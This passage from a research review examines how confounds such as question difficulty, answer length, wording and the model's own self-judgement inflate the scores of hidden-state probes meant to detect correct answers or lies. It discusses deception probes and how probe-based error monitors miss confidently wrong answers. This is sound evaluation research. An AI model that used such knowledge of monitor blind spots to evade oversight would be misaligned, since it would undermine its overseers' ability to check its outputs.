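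Unlike the text-only baselines, token confidence, the probability that a model gives to its own words, comes from the model, so it may carry the same confounds as the probe. Comparing it with the probe shows whether the hidden states are needed when the output probabilities are available. Seo and colleagues found that instructing the model to answer in one word made these probabilities much more useful. With that instruction, confidence alone reached 0.731 on ParaRel with separate domains, above the probe's 0.703.

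Cho and colleagues found that hidden states are needed to identify true answers on some datasets but not others. They asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "True". On three ordinary question sets, this probability scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a classifier based on the average hidden states of right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.48, while the hidden-state classifier scored 0.93. They attribute the difference to misconceptions that the model confidently rates as true. The negation cue could also have helped the hidden-state classifier on TruthfulQA, though it is too weak to explain the whole gap.

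For a probe that reads the model partway through an answer, the hardest question-only baseline to beat is a second probe that reads the same model at the end of the question, before the answer begins. This second probe can use the model's own representation of difficulty, but no information about the attempt. Bulut calls it a stronger baseline than the text features in the pre-registered test. Villuri and colleagues used a related control in their one-word task by training a probe on the conclusion without its premises.

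If the later probe beats the earlier one on the same questions, the extra information must have come from what the model wrote in between. That information may be only the length of the answer so far, or a format that often accompanies mistakes. The later probe therefore also has to beat a baseline built from the text up to the same token.

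## Right and wrong answers to the same question

A question-only baseline controls for difficulty only as well as it measures difficulty. Researchers can avoid measuring it by comparing a model's right and wrong attempts at the same question, since difficulty is the same for every attempt.

### Holding the question fixed

To make this comparison, researchers have the model answer each question several times, with enough randomness in its word choice for the answers to differ. They drop questions with only right or only wrong answers, then calculate an AUROC for each remaining question, or a single AUROC over all pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question.

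They can run this test on an ordinary probe trained on answers to many questions. But such a probe may have learned mainly to tell easy questions from hard ones, and missed a weaker signal about the attempt. Some researchers therefore centre the hidden states before training, which means subtracting from each attempt's hidden state the average over all attempts at the same question. Take h = a·y + b·z + noise again, where y is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and z is now the question's difficulty. All attempts at a question share the same z, so

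h − h̄ = a·(y − ȳ) + noise

where the bar marks the average over the question's attempts. The difficulty term has gone, and so has anything else that adds the same vector to every attempt, whether or not anyone thought to measure it. Centring matters only in training. At test time it subtracts the same number from all of a linear probe's scores on a question, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Whatever varies between attempts survives, such as the length of the answer.

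The design needs many samples. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, had the code model DiffuCoder attempt 120 programming tasks five times each, and only 19 tasks had both passing and failing programs. Results for single questions are also noisy. If a score is unrelated to correctness, its AUROC on a question with m right and n wrong answers varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). This is 0.19 for five right and five wrong answers, and 0.04 for 128 of each. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise, so a few attempts at each can show whether a signal exists on average, but finding out which questions it comes from can take hundreds of attempts at each.

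Keeping only questions with both right and wrong answers also leaves out many errors. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models continue their own wrong attempts at hard maths problems many times from different points. More than half of the wrong attempts were at problems the model almost never solved, even from the start. For these problems, a same-question comparison has few or no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

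Keeping only questions with both right and wrong answers also leaves questions that are more alike in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured how well a certainty score computed from token probabilities ranks questions by the model's pass rate. The result fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they restricted the questions in this way. The score's within-question AUROC was 0.615, which differed from 0.666 by an amount within the noise. So when a probe does worse within questions than across them, part of the gap may come from dropping the very easy and very hard questions.

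### Four tokens into the reasoning

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer each of 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark once. Half the problems were rated easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline, built from token uncertainty and the length so far, reached 0.59. David concluded that the model assesses its own chances of success within a few tokens.

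Neither of those features describes the question. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score based only on which half a problem belongs to has an AUROC of about 0.77. When David evaluated the probe on each half separately, its AUROC was 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. Difficulty still varies within each half, because each contains two of the benchmark's difficulty levels and the ratings don't capture all the variation in difficulty.

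Bulut could not compare right and wrong answers to the same question with only one answer per problem, so Bulut rebuilt the probe on a public collection of answers by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. Bulut ran these answers through a compressed copy of the model to get the hidden states, then trained and tested the probe on separate problems. The pooled test used eight answers to each problem. The within-question test used all 5,632 answers to the 22 problems that accounted for 94% of the failures in the collection.

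The table gives the AUROCs at different points in the reasoning. Both within-question columns weight each problem by its number of failures.

| Tokens of reasoning | Ordinary probe, pooled | Ordinary probe, within question | Centred probe, within question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 64 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.532 |
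| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 256 | 0.565 | 0.530 | 0.536 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

At four tokens, the pooled score reproduces David's, but the within-question score is at chance (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). Nearly all of the probe's success in this reconstruction therefore came from distinguishing one problem from another.

The chance result at four tokens is unsurprising. The tokens so far determine a model's hidden states, so two attempts at the same problem that open with the same four tokens have identical hidden states at that point, and no probe can separate them. Reasoning models tend to open in a few stock ways, so many of the 256 attempts at a problem probably started identically. The results at 128 tokens and beyond are stronger evidence because the attempts have had time to diverge by then.

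The reconstruction matches the original less well after the first few tokens. David's probe stayed at around 0.8 past 100 tokens, while Bulut's pooled score had fallen to 0.561 by token 32. Bulut suggests that the probe detects a trace of the prompt that fades as the model generates text, but that does not explain why David's score did not fall too.

One possible reason is David's limit of 512 tokens per answer. About 620 of the 1,500 answers were wrong, and 566 were cut off at the limit. If the unfinished answers counted as wrong, most of the errors could have been long answers, and a probe could have predicted them from anticipated length. Nobody has tested this explanation.

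### Three problems out of 22

Bulut trained the centred probe after seeing the planned results, to check whether the ordinary probe had missed a signal about the attempt. The ordinary probe had missed very little. The centred probe's best average was 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), at 32 tokens. This is only just above the range of averages for centred probes trained on labels shuffled within each problem, which was 0.47 to 0.54.

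A centred probe can find only a signal that looks the same in different problems. To look for signals specific to one problem, Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems and tested it on held-out attempts. At four tokens these probes averaged 0.476, but three reached 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. The model failed on those three problems in only 18, 49 and 17 of 256 attempts.

On the first two problems, the failed answers were much shorter, with median lengths of 2,364 and 1,299 characters, compared with 15,321 and 5,168 for the right answers. The model occasionally skipped the reasoning on these problems and answered almost immediately, which the probe could detect from the opening tokens. Holding the question fixed had removed difficulty as a confound, but length was again confounded with correctness.

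Length does not explain the result on the third problem, where right and wrong answers were about equally long. Bulut describes the result as a genuine early difference in content. The evidence is weak, because the best of the 22 probes sometimes reached 0.76 with shuffled labels, nearly as high as the 0.78 with the real labels. The centred probe scored only 0.33 on this problem, so any signal there seems to point opposite to the direction the other problems share.

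These three problems hardly affect the averages in the table. They account for 84 of the 2,178 failures, or 4% of the weight, while two problems with 216 and 223 failures account for 20%. Weighting every problem equally would give these three 14%. Weighting by the number of right–wrong pairs raised the ordinary probe's figure at four tokens from 0.496 to 0.515, still indistinguishable from chance. The averages therefore barely reflect rare failures on problems that a model usually solves, where a monitor might be most useful.

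### Hasty answers to logic puzzles

A different model and task produced a clearer within-question signal. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. In each puzzle, the model had to use a list of facts and rules to classify a statement as true, false or unknown. It answered each puzzle four times. The probe used the hidden states up to the 48th token of the answer, and Kirin excluded answers in which the model had stated a conclusion by then.

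On a first set of 599 puzzles, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 across questions, against 0.515 for token confidence. Kirin then built a second set of 1,164 puzzles to test whether difficulty explained this result. A baseline combining token confidence with six facts about the puzzle, such as the number of rules and the depth of the proof, scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the score to 0.734, but the interval for the gain just included zero.

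Kirin also tried the more demanding baseline, which includes the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. This baseline scored 0.709, and adding the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the answer raised the score by 0.049, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.089. The start of the answer therefore contained some information missing from the model's representation of the puzzle.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question gives a consistent result. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for token confidence and the puzzle's features. Across all 237 pairs, from 130 puzzles, the probe scored the right answer higher in 71% (interval 65% to 77%). In the first set, it did so in 68% of 209 pairs.

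The right answer usually stated its result later than the wrong one, and the probe's success depended heavily on this. The probe correctly ranked 76% of the 185 pairs in which the wrong answer stated its result first, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. Almost all of the results came after the 48 tokens that the probe used, so it must have picked up an early sign that the model was about to answer.

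A simple word-frequency classifier given only the text of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, and DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, ranked 72%. Some such result is to be expected, because the model's hidden states can differ between two attempts at the same question only if the text differs. A hidden-state probe might still do better if the model extracts information from the text that a separate classifier would miss. On this set, the probe did not beat either of these classifiers, though it did beat a second fine-tuned language model.

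Two further tests were inconclusive. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K, and in 57% of 102 pairs on the logic task with a sister model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both intervals include 50%. On GSM8K, the result appeared at about the same point in right and wrong answers, so a probe that detects haste would have had little basis for telling them apart.

Haste is therefore the most likely explanation for the puzzles and for two of Bulut's three problems. It is a property of the attempt and may well cause the error, so detecting it could help an operator decide which answers to discard. But a probe that detects haste will wrongly flag quick answers that are correct and miss long, careful answers that are wrong.

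### Finished programs and intermediate answers

Early hidden states may contain little sign of an error that the model has yet to make. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty over the opening tokens was a good indicator of a question's difficulty but was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. The within-question signal was stronger near the end of the response but still modest, with an average AUROC of 0.633 when they scored only the tokens of the final answer.

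Miglani and colleagues found a stronger signal in hidden states from finished programs. They studied six diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Among programs for the same task, the best layer's AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the six models. DiffuCoder's probe reached 0.842 with the hidden states centred.

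The model's own token probabilities did about as well as the probe. For DiffuCoder, a simple measure of certainty scored 0.838 on the same programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and the probability of the program's text scored 0.703. The DiffuCoder figures come from 95 programs for 19 tasks, and the paper has no valid confidence intervals for the comparison. It also picked the best layer using the same scores it reports, which favours the probe.

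In another test, Miglani and colleagues made small edits to working code, such as replacing < with <=, and compared edited programs that still passed their tests with edited programs that failed. Such edits barely change a program's length or style, so length is less of a problem here. DiffuCoder's probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. But an edit that breaks the code may also make its text less probable, so the probe could still be detecting improbable text rather than incorrect code.

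Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied the answers a model reaches partway through its reasoning. They split each reasoning trace where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, used another language model to grade the answer in each piece, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the piece. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 on almost every dataset and exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME test set had 104 pieces from 25 problems.

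Bulut predicts that these scores would shrink substantially if the probes were evaluated within each question. Nobody has tested this, although the data would allow it. One model's test set has 3,380 marked pieces from 491 MATH problems, or about seven per problem, but Zhang and colleagues report only pooled scores. A fair test would have to control for each piece's position in the trace. A model that corrects itself moves from wrong answers to right ones, so a probe could rank the pieces of one trace quite well just by detecting how far along they are.

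They also used the probe to stop the reasoning once it rated an answer as probably correct. This saved 24% of the tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.2% compared with 88.6%. This result doesn't prove that the probe evaluates each answer. A probe that detected only difficulty would stop easy problems at the first answer and let hard ones continue, which could also save many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

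Difficulty alone does not explain every probe result. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the final result of each attempt and tested it at the last step of the reasoning. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both Qwen3 models, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier based on text features. They then examined the errors the probe missed, which were the wrong answers it gave at least a 50% chance of being right.

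With the larger model, the probe missed 47% of errors in attempts that stayed recoverable to the end, and 81% in recoverable attempts that a single step had ruined. It missed about the same share as in the ruined attempts on problems the model could hardly ever solve, where a probe that tracks difficulty should miss the fewest errors. One explanation is that the model was confident in these wrong answers and the probe was tracking that confidence.

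### Answers that the model misjudges

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this possibility by separating whether an answer is right from whether the model thinks it is. The second variable is self-judgement. After the model has answered, a further prompt asks whether it believes the answer is correct, and the probability of "Yes" against "No" gives its judgement. The two variables define four cells:

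| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

In cells A and D the judgement is accurate, so those answers cannot show whether a probe reads correctness or self-judgement. In B and C the judgement is wrong, so a probe for correctness should score B above C, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse.

Lu took the average hidden state in each cell, at the last token of the answer and before the question about it, and defined three directions:

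W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_truth compares right with wrong answers at each value of self-judgement. W_meta compares accepted with rejected answers at each value of correctness. W_mix is the direction a researcher would get from examples on which the model judges itself accurately. When W_truth and W_meta are added together, μ_B and μ_C cancel and the rest is μ_A − μ_D, so

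W_mix = W_truth + W_meta

To see which part wins in a conflict, suppose that

h = α·o·v + β·s·u + η·o·s·k + noise

where o is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and s is +1 for an accepted answer and −1 for a rejected one. The model encodes correctness along v and self-judgement along u, and k allows for an interaction between them. Substituting the four averages gives W_truth = 2αv and W_meta = 2βu. Under W_mix, the average score in cell C minus the average score in cell B is

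4(β²|u|² − α²|v|²)

The probe therefore favours wrong answers that the model accepts whenever the model encodes its self-judgement more strongly than correctness.

Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and on questions about which actor played a role in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with both right and wrong answers and randomly picked one of each per question. One probe was the difference between the means of right and wrong answers, fitted without any information about self-judgement. Because every question supplied one of each, this direction is also the average difference within questions, so difficulty cancels out.

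This table shows how often the correctness-only probe scored an answer from cell C above one from cell B.

| Model | Fitted on maths, tested on films | Fitted on films, tested on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.874 | 0.686 |

In all eight comparisons, the probe tracked the model's judgement where it conflicted with the truth, and every interval is above 0.5. The models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, and this difference is enough for the probe's direction to reflect some self-judgement. For example, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 93% of its right maths answers and 75% of its wrong ones.

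W_truth balances self-judgement, which should have fixed this but did not. When Lu transferred W_truth to the other kind of question, it scored correct answers the model had rejected above wrong answers the model had accepted only 17% to 44% of the time. On new questions of the original kind, the figure was below 50% in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on maths, at 69%.

The formula allows for such a reversal. Under W_truth, the average score in cell B minus that in cell C is 4α(α|v|² − β v·u), which is negative when the overlap v·u is large enough. Alternatively, the yes-or-no label may be too crude. If a model is more confident in the right answers it accepts than in the wrong ones it accepts, the difference between cells A and C still partly reflects self-judgement.

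Length and text probability do not explain the pattern. Lu regressed both out of the scores and separately matched the conflicting answers on the total length of question and answer. In every case, W_meta still tracked self-judgement better than W_truth tracked correctness.

W_truth contained some information about correctness. A regression on all four cells compared answers to the same question with self-judgement held fixed, and right answers scored higher than wrong ones in all eight transfers. But the coefficient for correctness (0.10 to 0.23) was smaller than the one for self-judgement (0.35 to 0.69).

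These figures come from a selected sample, so they do not show how often a probe would mislead in ordinary use. Lu kept a pair of answers only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both. For OLMo-3-7B on maths, this left 362 of 1,584 pairs. As a result, cells B and C contain only answers about which the model was confidently mistaken. A probe that read the model's opinion perfectly would rank all of those conflicts wrongly, even if the opinion was usually accurate elsewhere.

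How much this matters depends on the purpose of the probe. A lie detector is meant to detect what the model believes, so a probe that tracks self-judgement may be close to what its designers want. An error alarm built on the same probe would miss the cases where the model is confidently wrong, which asking the model would not reveal either.

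## Datasets matched on length, wording and difficulty

Two answers to the same question can still differ in length and wording. Researchers who write their own test items can match these too, so that a probe cannot use them to tell true items from false ones. With existing data, they can instead subtract the part of the probe's score that the confound predicts. Both methods need reliable labels, because if the labels depend on length, the test is confounded again.

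### Labels that depend on length

Correctness labels often come from an automatic measure that compares the model's answer with a reference answer. One popular measure, ROUGE-L (F1), finds the longest sequence of words that the two share. It then combines recall, the share of the reference that this sequence covers, with precision, the share of the answer that it covers. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so it scores about 0.29. Several studies set the cut-off at 0.5, which would label this correct answer as wrong.

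Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what labelling mistakes do to AUROC. Let A be the true AUROC of a score, p the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and q the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1)(A − 0.5)

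When p and q are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every score's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the better of two scores is still higher.

If the score and the labels share a bias, the AUROC can make the score look better than it is. For example, if 30 of 50 short answers and 30 of 50 long answers are right, a score that simply ranks short answers above long ones has an AUROC of 0.5. If the labelling method wrongly rejects half of the right long answers, the answers labelled right are 30 short and 15 long, and those labelled wrong are 20 short and 35 long. The score's AUROC then rises to 0.65, while that of a perfect detector of correctness falls from 1 to 0.86.

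Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect across seven correctness measures, eight methods of scoring uncertainty, four question-answering datasets and four models. The methods included linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the answer. The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness measure, and the probes were among the methods that moved most. Answer length alone was competitive with the uncertainty methods under measures based on word overlap or text embeddings, but it ranked last when another language model judged the answers.

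Four people also checked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most. A judge and a score can still share some other bias, such as one toward a certain writing style.

### Padding the shorter prompt

If one group of prompts is longer than the other, researchers can add filler to the shorter ones. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tried this with residual rank, a measure of deception rather than truth. Residual rank measures how much of the variation in the hidden states across all of a text's tokens lies outside their eight main directions. Nyoma proposes that a model lying about something it knows has to represent both the known answer and the false one, which should raise residual rank. But residual rank also rises with the number of tokens, and the lies came from longer prompts because each included an instruction to play a role in a story.

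The padding test used 20 geography facts and one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Nyoma put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of the honest prompts until they were as long as the prompts for lies. The average residual rank of the honest prompts rose from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies. Padding closed about a quarter of the gap, and the lie still scored higher for all 20 facts.

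Padding does not control for the roleplay instruction, which appeared only in the prompts for lies, so the measure could be detecting roleplay rather than lying. Repeated filler may also be too weak a control for length, since hidden states over identical tokens are probably similar and add less variation than an instruction of the same length would. A roleplay instruction that asks for the true answer would control better for both roleplay and length.

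Filler can also disturb the model. In a separate experiment, Nyoma trained probes to detect lies in one model and tested them on another. With padded prompts, AUROC stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 for transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, but fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3, an almost complete reversal of the probe's rankings. Padding had also pushed Phi-3's honest and deceptive representations unusually far apart. Nyoma could not tell whether the filler had exposed a length confound in Phi-3 or introduced a new problem.

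### False conclusions made from the same words

To control for wording, Villuri and colleagues gave a model premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half were foils, each made by changing one thing in a valid conclusion. The edit reversed a claim in 527 of the 600 foils, and swapped names or parts of the sentence in the rest.

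Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 proof structures and tested it on the thirtieth, holding out each of the 30 in turn, so it could not succeed by recognising a structure from training. A baseline that measured how many words the conclusion shared with the premises scored 0.759, and one that used a separate text encoder scored 0.642.

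A second set added 503 foils generated by fixed rules. Across both sets, 73 foils rearranged essentially the same words as the valid conclusion, as in "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse". The probe scored 0.897 on these, whereas a probe that detected only which words were present would have scored close to 0.5.

Even so, a rearranged sentence can sound less plausible than the original, and a probe could detect that without comparing the sentence with the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises from the prompt and training a new probe.

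| Foils | Conclusion with premises | Conclusion alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Role swaps | 0.915 | 0.592 |

A probe that sees only the conclusion gets about two-thirds of the way from chance to the full score, so the figure of 0.964 greatly overstates how much the full probe learns about logical validity. This is mostly due to negations, on which the conclusion-only probe reached 0.933. Role swaps, such as switching the nurse and the doctor, are hard to detect without the premises. The full probe's score of 0.915 on these foils is some of the strongest evidence that a truth probe can detect more than a text's surface features, though there are only 46 of them.

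Most of what the probe found was also available from the model's output probabilities. The difference between the model's scores for YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.887. The model always answered YES because this difference was positive for every conclusion, but it was larger for the valid ones. Moving the cut-off for answering YES raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe beat the output scores by only about 0.01.

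The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 of the 1,200 trials wrongly, accepting every foil and rejecting every valid conclusion among them. Its own verdict therefore has an AUROC of 0 on those trials, while the probe scored 0.771. In Lu's experiments, probes mostly followed the model's opinion when it conflicted with the truth. The results might differ because the probe here judged a conclusion that the model had not produced itself, or because Lu tested only confident mistakes and Villuri and colleagues did not.

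### The maze

Villuri and colleagues' second task removes plausibility altogether. Each input lists moves on a grid, such as three units left and two units up, then states where an ant ends up. To make the false statements, they reshuffled the true endpoints among paths with the same number of moves, so every position occurs equally often as a true answer and as a false one. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500.

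With the moves included, the probe for Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.704 on paths of two or three moves, compared with 0.587 for the model's output scores. On paths of four to six moves, the probe scored 0.581 and the output scores 0.538. The model apparently works out some short paths but almost none of the longer ones, so a probe has little to detect on the long paths.

The 0.704 could come from matching numbers rather than tracking the ant. A path of three left and two up ends at (−3, 2), so the numbers in the moves reappear in the answer, and a probe could score above chance on such paths by checking whether they match. The design ensures that the stated position alone is no help, but it does not rule out comparing the position with the moves. A stricter set of foils would use the right numbers with the wrong signs or in the wrong order.

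### True statements that are improbable

Text probability is harder to match, because true sentences are usually more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark used some datasets in which true statements are more probable and others in which they are less probable. For the largest model they studied, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.95 on statements about what Spanish words mean and −0.89 on the same statements with "not" added. The correlation reverses because, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false.

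One probe was trained on 10,000 non-factual texts, each ending in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. It did worse than chance on some sets where true statements were improbable. A truth probe that works on both the plain and the negated statements must therefore be using something besides probability.

A high score on plain statements doesn't show that a probe will work on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues found that in early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe scored near-perfectly on plain city statements but ranked false negated statements above true ones. To see why, they compared a general direction, which separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", with a direction whose meaning reverses when "not" is added. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general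 one for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more.

### Adding steps

The same study varied difficulty by increasing the number of operations needed to check a statement. Its nine tasks form three groups.

| Task | What has to be checked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Lyon is in France. |
| F1 | One fact, negated | Lyon is not in Peru. |
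| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Lyon is in France and Oslo is in Norway. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Lyon, Nice. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Italy and 1 in Peru: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo, Nice. |
| A1–A3 | One, two or three arithmetic operations | (20 + 16)/(12 − 8) = 9 |

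Each task contains equal numbers of true and false statements, so knowing which task a statement comes from doesn't help predict whether it is true. A probe therefore can't score well by detecting difficulty. The experiment measures how well a probe can tell true statements from false ones as they get harder to check.

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task. Scores were nearly perfect on F0 to F3 and dropped to about 0.82 on F4. F3 looks like a counting task, but it can be solved by checking that both cities are in the country. To find where the drop began, they made versions of F4 with three and four cities. Scores fell with three cities and hardly fell further with four or five. In arithmetic, the probe worked well for a single operation at layer 25, but true and false statements overlapped more with two operations and still more with three.

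Probes also failed to carry over from easier tasks. The F3 probe scored 0.57 on F4, well below the 0.82 of a probe trained on F4 itself. F4's hidden states therefore contain a usable signal that the F3 probe misses. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The drop in the counting tasks also appeared in the other three models they tested, which have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. (All these figures are for bare statements, and some of them change when the prompt asks the model to judge correctness.)

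Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the statements get longer as they get harder, so length could contribute to the decline. Their results with shorter lists suggest that length is not the main cause. Going from two cities to three adds one name and produces most of the decline, while going from three to five adds two names and changes little. They have no comparable check for the arithmetic tasks.

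A further possibility is that the model cannot do the harder tasks. The study did not test whether Llama itself could count the cities or do the sums, and if it could not, its hidden state would contain little information about truth for even a perfect probe to detect. Truth does account for less of the variation in the hidden state on the harder tasks. At layer 25, the learned direction accounted for 17% of the variation on F0 and 1% on F4. A confound dominates a class-mean probe when ρ|b|² exceeds |a|², so one too weak to matter on simple facts could dominate on harder statements, where truth is encoded more weakly.

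### From easy questions to hard ones

An older experiment gave more favourable results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on twelve datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

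In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe therefore had to work on harder questions without relying on what the model was about to say. They defined difficulty differently depending on the dataset. For questions about cities, they used the city's population, with smaller cities counted as harder. For addition, they used the size of the smaller number, and for several reading tasks, how well other language models from the Pythia family did on the question.

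The best kind of probe averaged 0.79. Probes that had learned Bob's errors averaged 0.53 at identifying the correct answers, and probes trained on Alice's hard questions averaged 0.87. The best probe thus recovered about 75% of the gap between them. Results varied a good deal between datasets, from 92% for whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere to 40% for science questions. (For two datasets the gap was too small for the percentage to mean anything.)

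These results are compatible with those of Poulis and colleagues because the two studies use different kinds of difficulty. In Mallen's addition task, easy and hard questions have the same form and need the same single operation, whereas going from F3 to F4 introduces counting. A probe may well generalize from famous cities to obscure ones but fail when the model has to perform a new operation. Mallen and colleagues had also trained each model on the task, including the hard questions, which may have made its answers easier for a probe to detect.

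A probe for problems too hard for people to check needs both kinds of transfer. The evidence for the first kind is fairly good, at least in models fine-tuned on the task. For the second kind, a high score on simple facts is weak evidence that a probe will work on multi-step reasoning.

### Matching or subtracting

Matching changes the data so that the confound is equally common among true and false items. Residualising keeps the data and uses regression to remove the part of a score or hidden state that the confound predicts. Brain-imaging researchers have faced the same choice. In *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain represents familiar names, the researchers could choose famous names of suitable lengths but could not choose the names of participants' relatives and friends, so they regressed name length out of the brain data.

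Matching and residualising both lose more information as the confound and the label become more strongly correlated. Suppose again that truth and a confound each take two equally common values, with correlation ρ. The simplest form of matching discards items until all four combinations are equally common, which leaves a fraction 1 − ρ of the data. Residualising keeps every item but removes the part of the label that the confound predicts, which leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the label's variance.

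| Correlation ρ | Data left after matching | Label variance left after residualising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Residualising keeps more of the data than matching does, but it makes stronger assumptions. An ordinary linear regression removes only a straight-line relationship, so if accuracy rises and then falls as prompts get longer, much of the effect of length will remain. Matching avoids this problem, but its results apply only to the kinds of item that could be matched, such as role swaps or lists of cities. Neither method controls for an unmeasured confound, unless the matched items happen to share it.

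Residualising can also subtract too much. The probe in the earlier worked example gave each statement a score of y + 2z, where y is truth, z is the confound and their correlation ρ is 0.5. Regressing this score on z alone gives a coefficient of 2.5, because z also predicts some of y. Subtracting 2.5z leaves y − 0.5z. Without noise, this new score always ranks true statements above false ones, which is an improvement, but it is too low for statements with z = +1. If the regression includes both y and z, the coefficient on z is 2, and subtracting 2z leaves exactly y. Including y requires truth labels and items in which truth and the confound disagree.

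*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) uses the simpler version for uncertainty scores. It fits a line that predicts a score from output length, then keeps the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If long answers are wrong more often, this removes some valid evidence of error along with the bias.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether correctness explains the correlation between a confidence score and answer length. The raw correlation was between −0.11 and −0.25 for three models on two trivia datasets. The paper then removes what correctness predicts from both variables and correlates what is left. On PopQA the correlation almost vanished, so confident answers were shorter mainly because correct answers were shorter. On TriviaQA it stayed at −0.18 and −0.17 for two of the models, which points to a small effect of length itself.

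The regression also has to be fitted on training data alone, because using the test items would leak information about them into the adjustment. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, another brain-imaging study, estimates the coefficients on the training participants and applies them unchanged to the rest. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tests, after each correction, whether the brain data can still predict the confound and whether the confound can still predict the label. Researchers could run the first test on truth probes by training a second probe to predict length or difficulty from the adjusted hidden states.

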